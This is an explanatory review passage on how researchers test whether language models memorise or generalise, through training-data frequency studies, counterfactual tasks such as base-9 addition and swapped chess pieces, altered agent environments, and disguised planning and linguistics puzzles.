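When the training data are private, researchers sometimes look in a model's behaviour for signs that it relies on memorised answers. In *Learned or Memorized?*, Djiré, Barr and colleagues (2026) made small changes to the prompts in 19 programming benchmarks and measured how sharply the performance of eight open code models fell. They assume that performance falls more when a model has memorised the answers than when it has learned a general skill. Defects4J, a collection of software bugs that many researchers suspect has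 leaked into training data, had sensitivity scores of 0.2 to 0.4, compared with 0.5 to 0.8 for other program repair benchmarks. CVEFixes, a collection of security flaws also suspected of leaking, scored below 0.1.

Djiré and colleagues suggest that the models may be generalising on these benchmarks, but a low score could have other explanations. If a model does badly on the original prompts, its performance cannot fall much, and a model that gives the same verdict on every program would have a sensitivity of zero. A high score is also ambiguous, as the researchers acknowledge, because the model may lack the knowledge to handle the altered prompt.

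### Frequency, similarity and accuracy

If models rely on the examples they were trained on, they should do better on problems that resemble more of those examples. Several studies have tested for this pattern, and their results seem to conflict.

Razeghi, Logan and colleagues (2022), in *Impact of Pretraining Term Frequencies on Few-Shot Reasoning*, found a strong link in arithmetic. They tested GPT-J-6B, an open model that trained on a public 800-gigabyte collection of English text called the Pile. They counted how often each number occurs in the Pile and calculated

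Δ = (accuracy on the most frequent 10% of numbers) − (accuracy on the least frequent 10%)

With two worked examples in the prompt, the model got 35.9% of multiplications right, and Δ was 77.6 percentage points. For addition, it got 88.2% right, and Δ was 16.8 points. Converting decades to years only requires adding a zero. With 16 examples in the prompt, the model did this perfectly, so there was no gap.

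Even the rarer numbers in this experiment occurred millions of times, so the model had seen all of them. Razeghi and colleagues also make no causal claim. Common numbers are often small or round and therefore easier to multiply, which could explain some of the gap.

In *Data Similarity is Not Enough to Explain Language Model Performance*, Yauney, Reif and Mimno (2023) found no such link between similarity and performance when they compared whole texts. They compared the multiple-choice tasks in BIG-bench Lite, a varied set of benchmarks, with the public pretraining data of three models. Their measures of similarity included overlap in word pairs, cosine similarity between embeddings, and how well a model predicted the text. None of the 30 correlations between similarity and score was significant after correction for the number of tests. Within each task, the questions the models got right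 were not consistently closer to any training document than the ones they got wrong.

The measures were also inconsistent with each other. Maximum cosine similarity and MAUVE, which compares whole collections of embeddings, should both be higher for more similar texts, but their correlation across the tasks was −0.48 for one corpus and −0.38 for the other. Neither correlation was significant.

The comparison between tasks was not very sensitive because, with at most 18 tasks, a correlation needed a magnitude of about 0.7 to pass the corrected significance threshold. The strongest was −0.67, between the difference in word pairs and the score of Flan-T5 XL, the best of the three models. A negative correlation is what one would expect if similarity helps. Yauney and colleagues say they have not disproved a link between similarity and performance.

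They did find a link between accuracy and similarity to the training data when they held the task constant. They asked a model whether forum posts were about bicycles or theoretical computer science, and accuracy tended to fall as they translated more of each post out of English. They then asked whether the same posts were posted in the morning or the afternoon. The posts were just as similar to the training data as before, but the model did no better than chance.

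*Generalization v.s. Memorization* (Wang, Antoniades and colleagues, 2024) counted pairs of related phrases, one from a question and one from its answer. If the question's phrase occurs 1,000 times in the corpus and the answer's phrase is in the same document 50 of those times, the pair gets a probability of 50/1,000, or 0.05. The paper compared these probabilities with those that the Pythia models, which were also trained on the Pile, gave to the answers.

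For TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions, the correlation was above 0.35 with three-word phrases. It was weaker for MMLU and not significant for translation. But accuracy rose with the number of pairs on all three, at least in the larger models. More relevant text seems to have helped the models translate, but they weren't just reproducing the most frequent pairings.

| Study | What it measures in the training data | What it compares this with | Link |
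|---|---|---|---|
| Razeghi and colleagues | How often a number occurs | Accuracy on problems with that number | Strong for multiplication |
| Yauney and colleagues | Similarity of whole texts | Accuracy on tasks and questions | None significant across benchmarks |
| Wang and colleagues | How often phrases from question and answer occur together | Probability of the answer | Varies by task |
| Ruis and colleagues | Estimated effect of each document on the weights | Probability of the answer | Methods for mathematics, answers for facts |

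These results can all be true because they concern different properties of the data. For the question "What is 24 times 18?", a bus timetable that contains the number 24 a hundred times adds a hundred to its frequency but contains nothing about multiplication. A page that explains long multiplication with other numbers doesn't change that frequency, or how often 24 occurs near 432, but it could have a large influence on the answer. The page with the closest embedding to the question might be a worksheet of similar questions with no answers. Frequency can still predict accuracy, because if more pages contain 24, more of them are likely to multiply it by something.

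The comparisons also differ. Arithmetic problems of one type are about equally difficult, which makes an effect of frequency easier to detect, while benchmarks differ greatly in difficulty, which can hide an effect of similarity. The distance to the closest document also doesn't reflect how many close documents there are, and a model may learn more from a thousand fairly similar pages than from one very similar page.

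More recent work suggests that the choice of what to count still matters. *Predicting Linear Relational Decodability Without the Relation* (2026) examined how Olmo 3 7B gets from the subject of a fact to its object, such as from a country to its capital. The paper measured how closely a simple linear formula reproduces that step, which is not the same as accuracy. This closeness had a correlation of 0.57 with the number of documents that mention the object, but only 0.14, which was not significant, with the number that mention the subject.

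### Training with and without the data

Determining whether a model relied on particular data requires comparing models trained with and without it, as in Filtered Corpus Training. Correlations can't settle the question. The experimenter should replace the removed data with other text, so that both models train on the same amount, and test both on an unrelated task to check that the change did not affect the model in general. If the difference between the models is small enough to be due to chance, the experimenter should also repeat the training.

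Yauney and colleagues proposed a version of this in which researchers would build corpora that are more or less similar to a given task. *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* (2025) describes a method for doing so, which scores a sample of documents by their similarity to more than 14,000 benchmark examples, then trains a classifier to select similar documents from the full pool. The improvement in the title is compatible with the earlier lack of correlation, because changing the corpus while keeping the benchmarks the same removes the differences in difficulty between tasks. This comparison doesn't show which of the selected documents helped, or whether they taught the tasks themselves or more general skills.

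Such experiments are expensive. A common rule of thumb is that training takes about 6 × N × D arithmetic operations, where N is the number of parameters and D the number of tokens. For a 7-billion-parameter model and the 5.93 trillion tokens of Olmo 3's main pretraining stage, that is

6 × (7 × 10⁹) × (5.93 × 10¹²) ≈ 2.5 × 10²³

Retraining one model would take about 170,000 hours on an H100 chip that manages 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second, and the result would apply to only one task. Embedding the whole of Olmo 3's pretraining mix for a search would take about 38,000 hours.

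Bordt and Pawelczyk reduced the compute needed by running ten experiments in a single training run. Together these changed 1.8% of the data, and the model's accuracy on 10,000 unrelated benchmark questions was 55.15%, compared with 55.51% for the ordinary model. By the same rule of thumb, the run would take about 1,300 chip-hours. The approach works only if the experiments don't affect each other, so the researchers first trained a partly finished model briefly on each experiment's data and measured the outcomes of all the others. They found no sign of interference except between benchmarks, where training on the answers to ARC-Easy, a set of science questions, raised accuracy on the harder ARC-Challenge by 6.2 points. Two closely related tasks would therefore need separate runs.

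Results from small models do not always hold for larger ones. In the same experiments, the mathematics problems helped only models with at least 546 million parameters. Testing only the smallest model, with 179 million, would have shown no benefit.

Adding data is also much easier than removing it. An experimenter who adds base-9 sums to a corpus knows where they are, and can test whether such sums teach a model to add in base 9. To test whether an existing model relied on the base-9 sums in its corpus, the experimenter has to find them, remove them and retrain the model. If the search finds only exact copies, the retrained model may still learn from near-copies, as happened with the deleted passages. If the experimenter removes everything that could help, including pages about carrying and number bases, the retrained model will probably fail, but that would not show that the original model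 needed to see any sums in base 9.

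## Changing the rules of a familiar task

Recasting requires only access to the finished model, so the tester doesn't have to retrain it. The tester rewrites a task that the model does well and compares the model's scores on the two versions.

A tester can recast a familiar task in two ways. Changed-rule variants alter a condition that people usually take for granted, so the correct answers change. Asking for 27 + 62 in base 9 is an example. Re-encoded variants, covered in the next section, replace names, letters, labels or notation but keep the underlying problem, for instance by writing 27 + 62 with invented symbols for the digits.

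The line between changing a task's rules and changing its notation isn't always sharp. If a tester keeps the digits in 27 + 62 but switches from base 10 to base 9, the answer changes from 89 to 100. But a tester could also start with the quantities twenty-five and fifty-six and write them in base 9. The problem is again 27 + 62, and the answer is still eighty-one, written as 100. A model could therefore solve the base-9 problem by converting the numbers to base 10, adding them, and converting the sum back.

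### One sum in two bases

In base 10, the units of 27 + 62 add up to 9, so there is no carry. The tens add up to 8, so the answer is 89.

Base 9 uses only the digits 0 to 8, and each column is worth nine times the one to its right. The same sum goes as follows:

1. In the units column, 7 + 2 makes a full nine. Write 0 and carry 1.
2. In the nines column, 2 + 6 plus the carried 1 makes another full nine. Write 0 and carry 1.
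3. The eighty-ones column contains only the carried 1. Write 1.

In base 9, 27 + 62 = 100. In base 10, the two numbers are 2 × 9 + 7 = 25 and 6 × 9 + 2 = 56. Their sum is 81, which is 9² and so is written as 100 in base 9.

A model that always carries at ten would answer 89, which is not a valid number in base 9. Other mistakes of this kind are harder to spot. For 25 + 36, carrying at ten gives 61, which is a valid number in base 9, but the correct answer is 62.

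### Addition in five bases

In a paper released in 2023 and published in 2024, Wu and colleagues changed the rules of eleven tasks and called the new versions "counterfactual" tasks. They tested OpenAI's GPT-4 and GPT-3.5, Anthropic's Claude 1.3 and the second-largest version of Google's PaLM-2. These models are now very old, so their scores are not a guide to what current models can do.

For arithmetic, the researchers used 1,000 two-digit sums in each of five bases. The prompt stated the base and listed its digits, then asked for a sum such as 59 + 37 in base 11 (the answer is 95). They ran the test with and without the instruction "Let's think step by step". For bases other than 10, they used only sums whose answers differ from the base-10 answers, so a model that ignored the stated base would score zero. The table gives accuracy in percent, without the step-by-step instruction unless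 noted.

| Model | Base 8 | Base 9 | Base 10 | Base 11 | Base 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 82.3 | 23.4 | 100.0 | 38.4 | 63.0 |
| GPT-4, step by step | 60.2 | 38.6 | 98.2 | 56.5 | 74.0 |
| GPT-3.5 | 8.3 | 6.6 | 100.0 | 3.8 | 17.7 |
| Claude 1.3 | 22.3 | 0.2 | 99.8 | 6.6 | 32.4 |
| PaLM-2 | 6.4 | 2.2 | 98.7 | 3.4 | 23.4 |

All four models were nearly perfect in base 10 and much worse in every other base. Longer numbers widened the gap. With four-digit numbers and step-by-step reasoning, GPT-4 scored 83.4% in base 10 and 14.6% in base 9.

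A model could score low just because it misunderstood the instruction, so each variant came with a comprehension check, a simpler question under the same altered condition. For arithmetic, the model had to give the number that comes after a given one. Half of the 200 questions in each base used numbers ending in the highest digit, which require a carry (in base 9, 20 follows 18), and the other half used numbers ending in 0, which don't.

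A model that ignored the instruction and counted in base 10 would still get about half of the base-9 questions right. Claude got 47.5% and PaLM-2 got 53.5%, so there is little evidence that either understood the instruction. Their low scores on the sums are therefore weak evidence about their ability to add. Wu and colleagues reply that failing such an easy question in base 9, after passing it in base 10, itself suggests that a model depends on base 10.

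GPT-4 got 90% of the base-9 questions right, so misunderstanding is a less plausible explanation for its low score. Even if all its mistakes were on questions with a carry, it still got 80% of those right. A model that handled each carry correctly 80% of the time, and made no other mistakes, would get about 80% of sums with one carry right and 64% of sums with two. GPT-4 got only 38.6% of the sums right.

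When GPT-4 reasoned step by step, worked examples in the prompt raised its accuracy in base 9 from 38.6% with no examples to 67.0% with two and 88.4% with sixteen. In base 8 its accuracy reached 99.9%. A single example lowered accuracy in bases 11 and 16, perhaps because those bases use letters as digits. Wu and colleagues conclude that more examples would probably not close the gap, since the gains were levelling off. But GPT-4 could evidently do most of these sums when given examples, so its score without them understates its ability.

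### Python, chess and other tasks

Python numbers the items in a list from 0, so the item at position 1 is the second one. The researchers described an invented language called ThonPy, which is identical to Python except that it counts from 1. Position 4 of the string "qrstu" is therefore "u" in Python and "t" in ThonPy.

In one test, the model had to predict the output of short programs. The researchers gave each program an uninformative name and removed the description of what it did, because that description would have been wrong in ThonPy. They scored only the 113 cases in which Python and ThonPy give different outputs. GPT-4's accuracy was 73.5% for Python and 24.8% for ThonPy. It got 90.9% on the comprehension check, which used simple questions like the one about "qrstu". GPT-3.5 fell from 54.0% to 10.6% on the programs but got only 25.9% on the check, so much of its fall may have come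 from failing to follow the description of ThonPy.

Subtracting one from every position would not reliably turn a ThonPy program back into Python, because dictionary labels and negative positions, which count from the end of a list, are the same in both languages. Wu and colleagues distinguish changes like this from more superficial ones that a model could reverse with a simple substitution. Their logic task may be one of the superficial ones. It replaced sensible premises with absurd ones such as "All corgis are reptiles", and a model could put the original words back, solve the familiar problem and translate the answer.

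In the chess task, the model had to judge whether a short opening was legal. In the variant, the knights and bishops swap starting squares. Normally, the bishop next to White's king can move out once the king's pawn has advanced. In the variant, a knight starts on that square, and the bishop starts one square further from the king, where its own pawns still block it. Half of the 400 openings were legal only under the usual setup and half only in the variant, so guessing would give 50% accuracy.

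GPT-4 scored 87.8% on ordinary chess and 53.6% on the variant, although it always identified the new starting squares correctly. Its score on the variant looks more like guessing, which would give about 50%, than like applying the usual setup, which would have made every answer wrong. The other three models scored 60% or less on ordinary chess, so their scores couldn't fall much before reaching chance.

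This table shows GPT-4's accuracy on all eleven tasks. GPT-4 used step-by-step reasoning on every task except writing code, which the researchers tested only without it. Where they tried several changes to a task, the table shows the result for one change, except for the compass task, where it shows an average.

| Task | Change | Usual (%) | Changed (%) | Check (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two-digit addition | Base 9 | 98.2 | 38.6 | 90.0 |
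| Predicting a program's output | Counting from 1 | 73.5 | 24.8 | 90.9 |
| Writing a program | Counting from 1 | 82.5 | 40.5 | 78.1 |
| Finding the subject and verb | Verb first, subject last | 76.0 | 70.0 | 99.0 |
| Logical deduction | Absurd premises | 98.8 | 82.7 | 97.4 |
| Placing objects by compass direction | Rotated axes | 98.0 | 15.3 | 100.0 |
| Drawing with code | Upside down | 86.0 | 52.0 | 87.0 |
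| Guitar chords | Two strings retuned | 42.5 | 10.0 | 100.0 |
| Notes of a melody | A different key | 64.3 | 44.9 | 94.3 |
| Legality of chess openings | Knights and bishops swapped | 87.8 | 53.6 | 100.0 |
| SET card game | New rule for numbers | 100.0 | 61.0 | 96.0 |

The drop ranges from 6 points for finding the subject and verb to more than 80 for the compass task. GPT-4 still usually did better than chance on the variants, which suggests that some of its skill carried over.

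### Keeping the difficulty equal

A fall in score is easiest to interpret if the two versions are equally hard. Wu and colleagues tried to choose bases of similar difficulty, but they acknowledge that exact equality may be impossible and that difficulty may have no objective measure. Base 11 has an extra digit to learn, while base 9 has fewer digits but more sums that run to three digits. Testing bases both above and below 10 helps, because if larger bases were simply harder, base 9 should have been easier than base 10.

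The restriction to sums with different answers also made the unusual bases a little harder, because every sum in bases 8 and 9 then involved a carry, while about a quarter of random two-digit sums in base 10 have none. This can't explain much of the gap, since GPT-4 got all the base-10 sums right when it answered directly, including those with carries.

Difficulty is a bigger problem for some other tasks. A musician asked for a note in an unfamiliar key may recall the tune in its usual key and then shift the note, which adds a step. Wu and colleagues point out that needing this extra step could itself be a sign that the musician learned the tune in only one key.

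The SET variant is harder for a different reason. In SET, three cards form a set if each attribute (colour, shape, shading and number) is either the same on all three or different on all three. Any two cards determine the third. If their numbers are 1 and 2, the missing number must be 3. The changed rule requires exactly two of the three numbers to match, so the missing number could be 1 or 2, and the player has to check which card is on the board. Some of GPT-4's fall from 100% to 61% may come from this extra work.

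The logic comparison used only examples in which GPT-4 already believed all the premises and its belief about the conclusion matched the right answer. GPT-4 could therefore have answered the original questions from general knowledge, without any deduction. This makes the comparison a good test of whether it relied on such knowledge, but it also makes the 98.8% a poor measure of its skill at logic.

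### Common and uncommon variants

When they answered directly, all four models did better in both base 8 and base 16 than in either base 9 or base 11. Bases 8 and 16 are much more common because programmers use them, but bases 9 and 11 are closer to base 10. If closeness to the usual condition mattered most, the models should have done better in bases 9 and 11.

This pattern is weaker for guitar tunings. Among the altered tunings, GPT-4 scored best with drop-D, a popular alternative, but only slightly. With the others, it generally did worse the further the tuning was from standard tuning.

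Researchers can also misjudge which condition is the usual one. In the compass task, north pointed towards smaller y values, as it does in most image-processing software. When the researchers swapped north and south, PaLM-2's step-by-step score rose from 84% to 95%. In some plotting libraries, y increases upwards, and PaLM-2's training data may have contained more examples of that convention.

Wu and colleagues designed their variants to depart from the usual conditions, but did not aim to make them absent from pretraining data. This is a weaker requirement than task novelty, and base-16 arithmetic is not novel, because the web has plenty of it. They note that scores might fall even further under conditions that a model had never seen.

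### Tests with newer models

Developers now train reasoning models to work through a problem at length before answering, which ought to help with unfamiliar rules. *When Can LLM Reasoning Reliably Reuse Intermediate Results?* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested eight open reasoning models on addition and multiplication problems in bases 7 and 10. The numbers had one to ten digits, and each model had 32 attempts at each problem. Every model solved every base-10 addition problem at least once. In base-7 multiplication, the models failed all 32 attempts on an average of 40% of the problems. Long multiplication is hard in any base, so the unusual base explains only part of these failures.

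Thirty-two attempts is also a generous allowance. The smallest model, with 1.5 billion parameters, solved 8% of three-digit additions in base 7 on its first attempt and 98% within 32. If a model had an 8% chance of success on every attempt at every problem, it would solve

1 − 0.92³² ≈ 93%

of the problems within 32 attempts. The model can evidently find the answers, but it is a long way from reliable. A fair test also needs ordinary sums of the same length for comparison, because even leading 2025 models made mistakes on long base-10 additions in *AI-rithmetic*.

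Some reasoning models do badly because they don't reason for long enough. In *Why Do Reasoning Models Lose Coverage?*, Nguyen, Shojaee and colleagues (2026) asked small models questions like "What is 6 + 3 in base-7?" (the answer is 12). By default, the models mostly went straight through the problem without checking their work. Making the response start with a word like "Okay" led them to check and revise their steps, which raised accuracy by up to 60%. On questions about capital cities, however, they reasoned at length when a short answer would have been more accurate. The models seem to have had some ability to work in base 7 without reliably recognising when to use it.

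In *Rethinking RL Evaluation* (2025), two models trained by reinforcement learning still scored much lower on problems whose premises contradicted familiar facts than on the ordinary test set. The 7-billion-parameter model scored 41.2%, compared with 74.8% on the ordinary set, and the 3-billion-parameter model scored 36.0%, compared with 64.2%. Both tended to fall back on what they already knew.

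*Vision Language Models are Biased* (2025) also found large errors in a related test, which asked models to count the pieces in images of altered chess starting positions. Three reasoning models scored above 26%, and two other models scored below 10%. Reasoning seems to have helped, but the task also requires reading an image accurately, so the scores are a poor guide to how well models would handle swapped knights and bishops described in words.

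The original tasks are still in use. *On the Eligibility of LLMs for Counterfactual Reasoning* (2025), for example, includes addition in unusual bases and Python with indexing that starts at 1. But none of the newer studies above repeated all eleven tasks, and the arithmetic results come from small or open models, so they don't give a single figure for how far the gap has closed. Very small models can now add in unusual bases if they have many attempts. The models tested still failed badly at multiplication in such bases and at reasoning from false premises.

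### Changing an agent's surroundings

The same approach works for agents, in which a language model pursues a goal by taking a series of actions. In *When Successful Strategies Fail*, Singh, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) studied agents that type commands into a computer terminal. They kept the instructions and scoring the same but changed something in the computer that a successful solution had relied on. For example, if an agent plans to save its results in a particular folder, they make that folder read-only. The instructions don't mention the change, so the agent has to discover it and find another way.

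They measure the effect by the adaptation gap:

Δ = P_base − P_novel

where P_base is the agent's success rate in the original environment and P_novel is its success rate in the altered one.

Most arbitrary changes would either make no difference or make the task impossible. The researchers therefore built the altered versions with an automated process that uses GPT-5.5, an OpenAI model:

1. GPT-5.5 attempts the original task several times. The process keeps the task if at least one attempt succeeds.
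2. GPT-5.5 examines these attempts and lists what they took for granted about the environment.
3. It changes the environment so that one of those assumptions fails, and writes a new solution that allows for the change.
4. The process keeps the altered version only if the new solution works, the original reference solution fails, and GPT-5.5 can solve it from the original instructions by adapting to the change.

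The researchers tested seven models on 345 pairs of tasks from three collections, with five attempts at each version. The table gives success rates in percent for two of the collections, Endless Terminals and Terminal-Bench 2.

| Model | Endless Terminals, original | Endless Terminals, altered | Terminal-Bench 2, original | Terminal-Bench 2, altered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 97.0 | 74.5 | 88.8 | 79.7 |
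| GPT-5.4-mini | 94.5 | 61.9 | 75.9 | 46.6 |
| Kimi-2.6 | 92.7 | 74.7 | 73.8 | 61.4 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 89.4 | 74.2 | 66.0 | 54.0 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 78.6 | 29.4 | 28.0 | 13.3 |
| Grok-4.20 | 71.9 | 35.5 | 40.0 | 16.6 |
| Mistral-Large-3 | 64.5 | 23.6 | 21.1 | 6.9 |

Every model did worse in the altered environments. On the third collection, TB-Lite, the average fell from 63.6% to 37.6%. Models that did better on the original tasks did not always do better on the altered ones. GPT-5.4-mini scored 5 points higher than DeepSeek-V4-Flash on the original Endless Terminals tasks but 12 points lower on the altered ones. The changes were based on assumptions in GPT-5.5's solutions, but they affected the other models too. Successful attempts that avoided the changed component were rare, at no more than 2.7%.

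Singh and colleagues also told the agents exactly what had changed, but not what to do about it. This makes the test more like those of Wu and colleagues, whose prompts always stated the new rule. On Endless Terminals, this information recovered an average of 71.7% of the lost performance. The rest of the gap must have another cause, which may partly be that the altered tasks take more work. Singh and colleagues also selected their test pairs to cover a range of difficulty, so the average gap doesn't show how much an ordinary change to a computer system would affect performance.

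Failing to notice the change explains only some of the failures. Another GPT-5.5-based model judged that GPT-5.5 recognised a difference in 80.6% of its attempts and Grok-4.20 in 80.0%. But GPT-5.5 revised its strategy in 77.5% of attempts and Grok-4.20 in only 47.1%. Weaker models more often repeated an approach that had already failed. More reasoning helped some models. GPT-5.4-mini's success rate on the altered tasks rose from 41.5% at low effort to 61.9% at high effort, but Kimi-2.6 did best at medium effort.

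Singh and colleagues call these changes "environmental novelty", but they define novelty by the assumptions behind a successful solution, not by what was in the training data. A read-only folder is a common problem, and the training data probably includes many questions about it. As with base 16, the condition is unexpected in that task but not new to the model.

Training can also make such changes less unexpected. The researchers trained Qwen3-8B, a small open model, on 8,000 ordinary terminal tasks, and its success rate on the altered Endless Terminals tasks rose from 7.1% to 11.1%. When they instead trained it on 4,000 ordinary tasks and altered versions of the same 4,000, the rate reached 29.5%, even though none of the test tasks was in the training set. If developers adopt this kind of training, later models may do better on such tests partly because they have practised in altered environments.

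## Changing the names, letters or notation of a task

A tester can also change a task's symbols but keep its rules. The correct answers stay the same, except that they are written in the new symbols. Researchers have done this with planning puzzles, problems about little-known languages, and classifying reviews as positive or negative. In a looser version, testers ask models to write ordinary programs in very unusual programming languages.

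### How re-encoding works

Let f be the function that gives the correct output for each input. The tester chooses a reversible map h for the inputs and a reversible map g for the outputs. The re-encoded task is then

f′(x′) = g(f(h⁻¹(x′)))

where x′ is a problem in the new symbols. Reading from the inside out, h⁻¹ recovers the original problem, f solves it and g puts the answer into the new symbols.

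Suppose both maps replace digits with letters, using A for 0, B for 1 and so on up to J for 9. The sum 27 + 62 becomes CH + GC. One way to solve it is to turn the letters back into digits, add 27 and 62 to get 89, and write that as IJ. Someone who knew the letters well could also add them directly, since H + C = J and C + G = I. A correct answer doesn't show which method a model used.

The maps have to be reversible because otherwise they destroy information. If 2 and 7 both became C, the problem would read CC + GC, which could stand for eight different sums.

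Let s(x) be the answer that some solver gives to problem x, right or wrong. The solver's method is independent of the symbols if

s(h(x)) = g(s(x))

for every x, so that disguising the problem does nothing except disguise the answer. Conventional planning software works like this. A language model that did would get the same score on both versions, so a reliable fall in score means that the original symbols were helping it. They may have helped in a perfectly respectable way, since a good name is often a clue to how something works.

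How much the prompt reveals about the maps also matters. If it lists the replacements, the model can simply translate. If it states all the rules in the new symbols, the model can work from those. But if it contains only solved examples, the model can directly learn only the replacements that appear in them.

### A planning puzzle in disguise

Blocksworld is a puzzle in which a robot hand moves blocks one at a time until they form the required stacks. Valmeekam, Kambhampati and their co-workers created a disguised version called Mystery Blocksworld, in which the actions have names like "attack", "succumb" and "overcome". The model has to work out what the actions do from their stated conditions and effects. Mystery Blocksworld is still in use, for example in a set of planning tasks in *AlgoPilot* (2026).

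Here is a small example with names of this kind:

| Ordinary name | Disguised name |
|---|---|
| Pick up x from the table | attack x |
| Put x down on the table | succumb x |
| Stack x on y | overcome x y |
| Lift x off y | feast x y |
| x has nothing on top of it | province x |
| x is on the table | planet x |
| The hand is empty | harmony |
| The hand is holding x | pain x |
| x is on y | x craves y |

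The model sees only the disguised rules:

- "attack x" requires province x, planet x and harmony. It makes all three false and pain x true.
- "succumb x" requires pain x. It makes pain x false, and makes province x, planet x and harmony true.
- "overcome x y" requires pain x and province y. It makes both false, and makes x craves y, province x and harmony true.
- "feast x y" requires x craves y, province x and harmony. It makes all three false, and makes pain x and province y true.

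At the start, c craves a. Planet a, planet b, province b, province c and harmony are also true. The goal is for a to crave b.

Only "overcome a b" can achieve the goal, and it requires pain a and province b. Province b is already true. The way to get pain a is "attack a", which requires province a, and that is false. "Feast c a" would make province a true, but it would also end harmony, which "attack a" needs too. "Succumb c" restores harmony. The solution is therefore:

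1. feast c a
2. succumb c
3. attack a
4. overcome a b

With the ordinary names, this plan is to lift c off a, put c on the table, pick up a and stack it on b. Most people would see the plan at once if given those names, although the disguised rules also contain everything needed to find it. The disguise keeps the possible states, the legal moves and the length of the shortest plan the same, but it stops a solver from using what it already knows about blocks and stacking, unless it recognises the puzzle.

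### Planning with random names

Mystery Blocksworld's vocabulary has been public for years, so current models may have been trained on it. Random strings avoid this problem. In *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners*, Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp (2025) used them to replace every name of an action, object or relation in eight kinds of planning problem, including Blocksworld. They generated 45 new tasks of each kind and used a validation program to check every plan. The models had no tools.

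These tasks are much harder than those in PlanBench, a common planning test for language models. PlanBench's Blocksworld problems have at most 5 blocks, while the ones here have up to 477, and some plans take more than 1,000 steps. The table shows how many of the 360 tasks each model solved.

| Model | Ordinary names | Random names | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0 | 0 | – |
| GPT-4.1 | 20 | 0 | 100% |
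| DeepSeek-R1 | 157 | 93 | 41% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 161 | 142 | 12% |
| GPT-5 | 205 | 152 | 26% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 233 | 203 | 13% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 245 | 231 | 6% |

Three conventional planning programs solved 204, 227 and 234 tasks, whether the names were ordinary or random. Gemini 3.1 Pro, a Google model from February 2026, solved more tasks than any of them with ordinary names, and more than two of them with random names. Earlier models had failed on almost all disguised problems. GPT-4.1's drop to zero is consistent with that, but it had solved only 20 tasks with ordinary names.

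Some scores rose when the names were random. Gemini 3 Pro solved 39 Blocksworld tasks instead of 35, and Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 34 transport tasks instead of 30. Random names probably don't make planning easier, so differences of a few tasks are likely to be chance, and the totals are more reliable.

A model can also recognise the original task despite the changes. Gemini models show their reasoning, and Corrêa and colleagues found that Gemini 3.1 Pro regularly identified four of the eight kinds of problem from their structure alone, but never the other four. For instance, it recognised Sokoban as a puzzle about pushing boxes around a grid, and could then use whatever it had learned about Sokoban in training.

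The model solved 97 tasks instead of 104 on the four kinds of problem it recognised, and 134 instead of 141 on the four it didn't, a loss of seven in each group. If recognition explained its success, it should have lost much more on the problems it didn't recognise. The equal losses are good evidence that the model can plan from unfamiliar descriptions, but they aren't conclusive, because a model may use a resemblance without mentioning it.

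The random names made Gemini 3.1 Pro use many more reasoning tokens, and it sometimes reached its limit of 65,536. Reaching the limit may have caused some of its failures on the disguised tasks.

In *When Planning Problems Become Hard for LLMs*, Debnath, Adedigba and Mallipeddi (2026) tested Qwen 2.5-72B, an older open model, on the same 40 small Blocksworld problems with increasing shares of the action and relation names replaced. No problem needed more than ten moves. The model solved 27 problems with the ordinary names, 25 with a quarter of the names replaced, 19 with half, 15 with three quarters and 16 with all of them.

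With only 40 problems, the small differences between neighbouring levels mean little. The fall from 27 to 16 is more convincing, partly because the problems were identical. The model attempted every problem, and its extra failures were malformed actions and actions that the rules didn't allow at that point. Debnath and colleagues attribute the whole fall to the names being harder to interpret. But their checker rejected any action with a name that wasn't in the disguised rules, so some plans may have failed because the model miscopied a meaningless word.

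### Respelling a language

Linguistics olympiads are contests in which school students work out the rules of a language from a few translated words or sentences. Each problem contains all the information a student needs, but a model that already knows the language can translate without working out the rules. *LingOly-TOO* (Khouja, Yang and colleagues, 2025) removed this advantage by respelling the languages in 82 problems from the UK contest.

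Randomly swapping letters would ruin many of these problems, because the relationships between letters are often part of the solution. In Turkish, for example, the suffix meaning "without" has four forms, and the last vowel of the word determines which one is correct. The form is -siz after e or i, -suz after o or u, -süz after ö or ü, and -sız after a or ı.

The vowels in each pair sound similar, which helps a solver find the rule. A valid respelling can exchange whole pairs but can't split them. For example, it could swap e with o and i with u, so that "evsiz" (homeless) becomes "ovsuz" and "tuzsuz" (unsalted) becomes "tizsiz". The suffix still matches the word's last vowel in the same way. If the respelling swapped only e and o, "evsiz" would become "ovsiz". Words with o would then take -siz and words with e would take -suz, a rule with no basis in how the vowels sound.

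The researchers wrote a set of such constraints for each problem by hand. They treated combinations like "sh" as single units and left unchanged the names of people, gods and sacred places, as well as loanwords that might help a solver. They removed details that would identify the language, such as where its speakers live. They generated up to six respellings of each problem, giving 6,995 small questions including the originals. Two medallists from the international contest checked a sample and confirmed that the same reasoning still solved the problems.

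The best score fell from about 0.59 on the original problems to 0.48 on the respelled ones, where 1 means every answer matched exactly. GPT-5 scored the 0.48, with 0.81 on the easiest respelled problems and no more than 0.31 on the hardest. Models did considerably better on the respelled problems when they reasoned more. Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 0.44 when it reasoned at length and 0.30 when it didn't, while OpenAI's o3-mini scored 0.31 at high effort and 0.13 at low effort. All these models are more than a year old. The planning results suggest that later models may lose less when a task is disguised, but planning problems state their rules in full and these problems don't.

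Khouja and colleagues checked whether the respelling stopped models from using what they already knew. They asked the questions without the information needed to solve them. GPT-4o still got 8% of the original questions right, including one that asked it to translate "A doctor went to Wales" into Welsh. It got only 2% of the respelled questions right.

The loss also depended on the language. Averaged over models and respellings, scores fell by 0.59 on both a Japanese and a Finnish problem, and by 0.57 on an Italian one. Among the harder problems, languages with more speakers generally had larger losses, as we would expect if the models had been relying on their knowledge of widely spoken languages. Majmudar and Filatova (2025), in *Can LLMs Solve and Generate Linguistic Olympiad Puzzles?*, noticed a related pattern in puzzles that had not been respelled. OpenAI's o1 solved 19 puzzles perfectly,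 mostly in well-documented languages such as Italian, Japanese, Turkish and Finnish. However, 15 of the 19 came from the three easier levels, so difficulty may explain part of that pattern.

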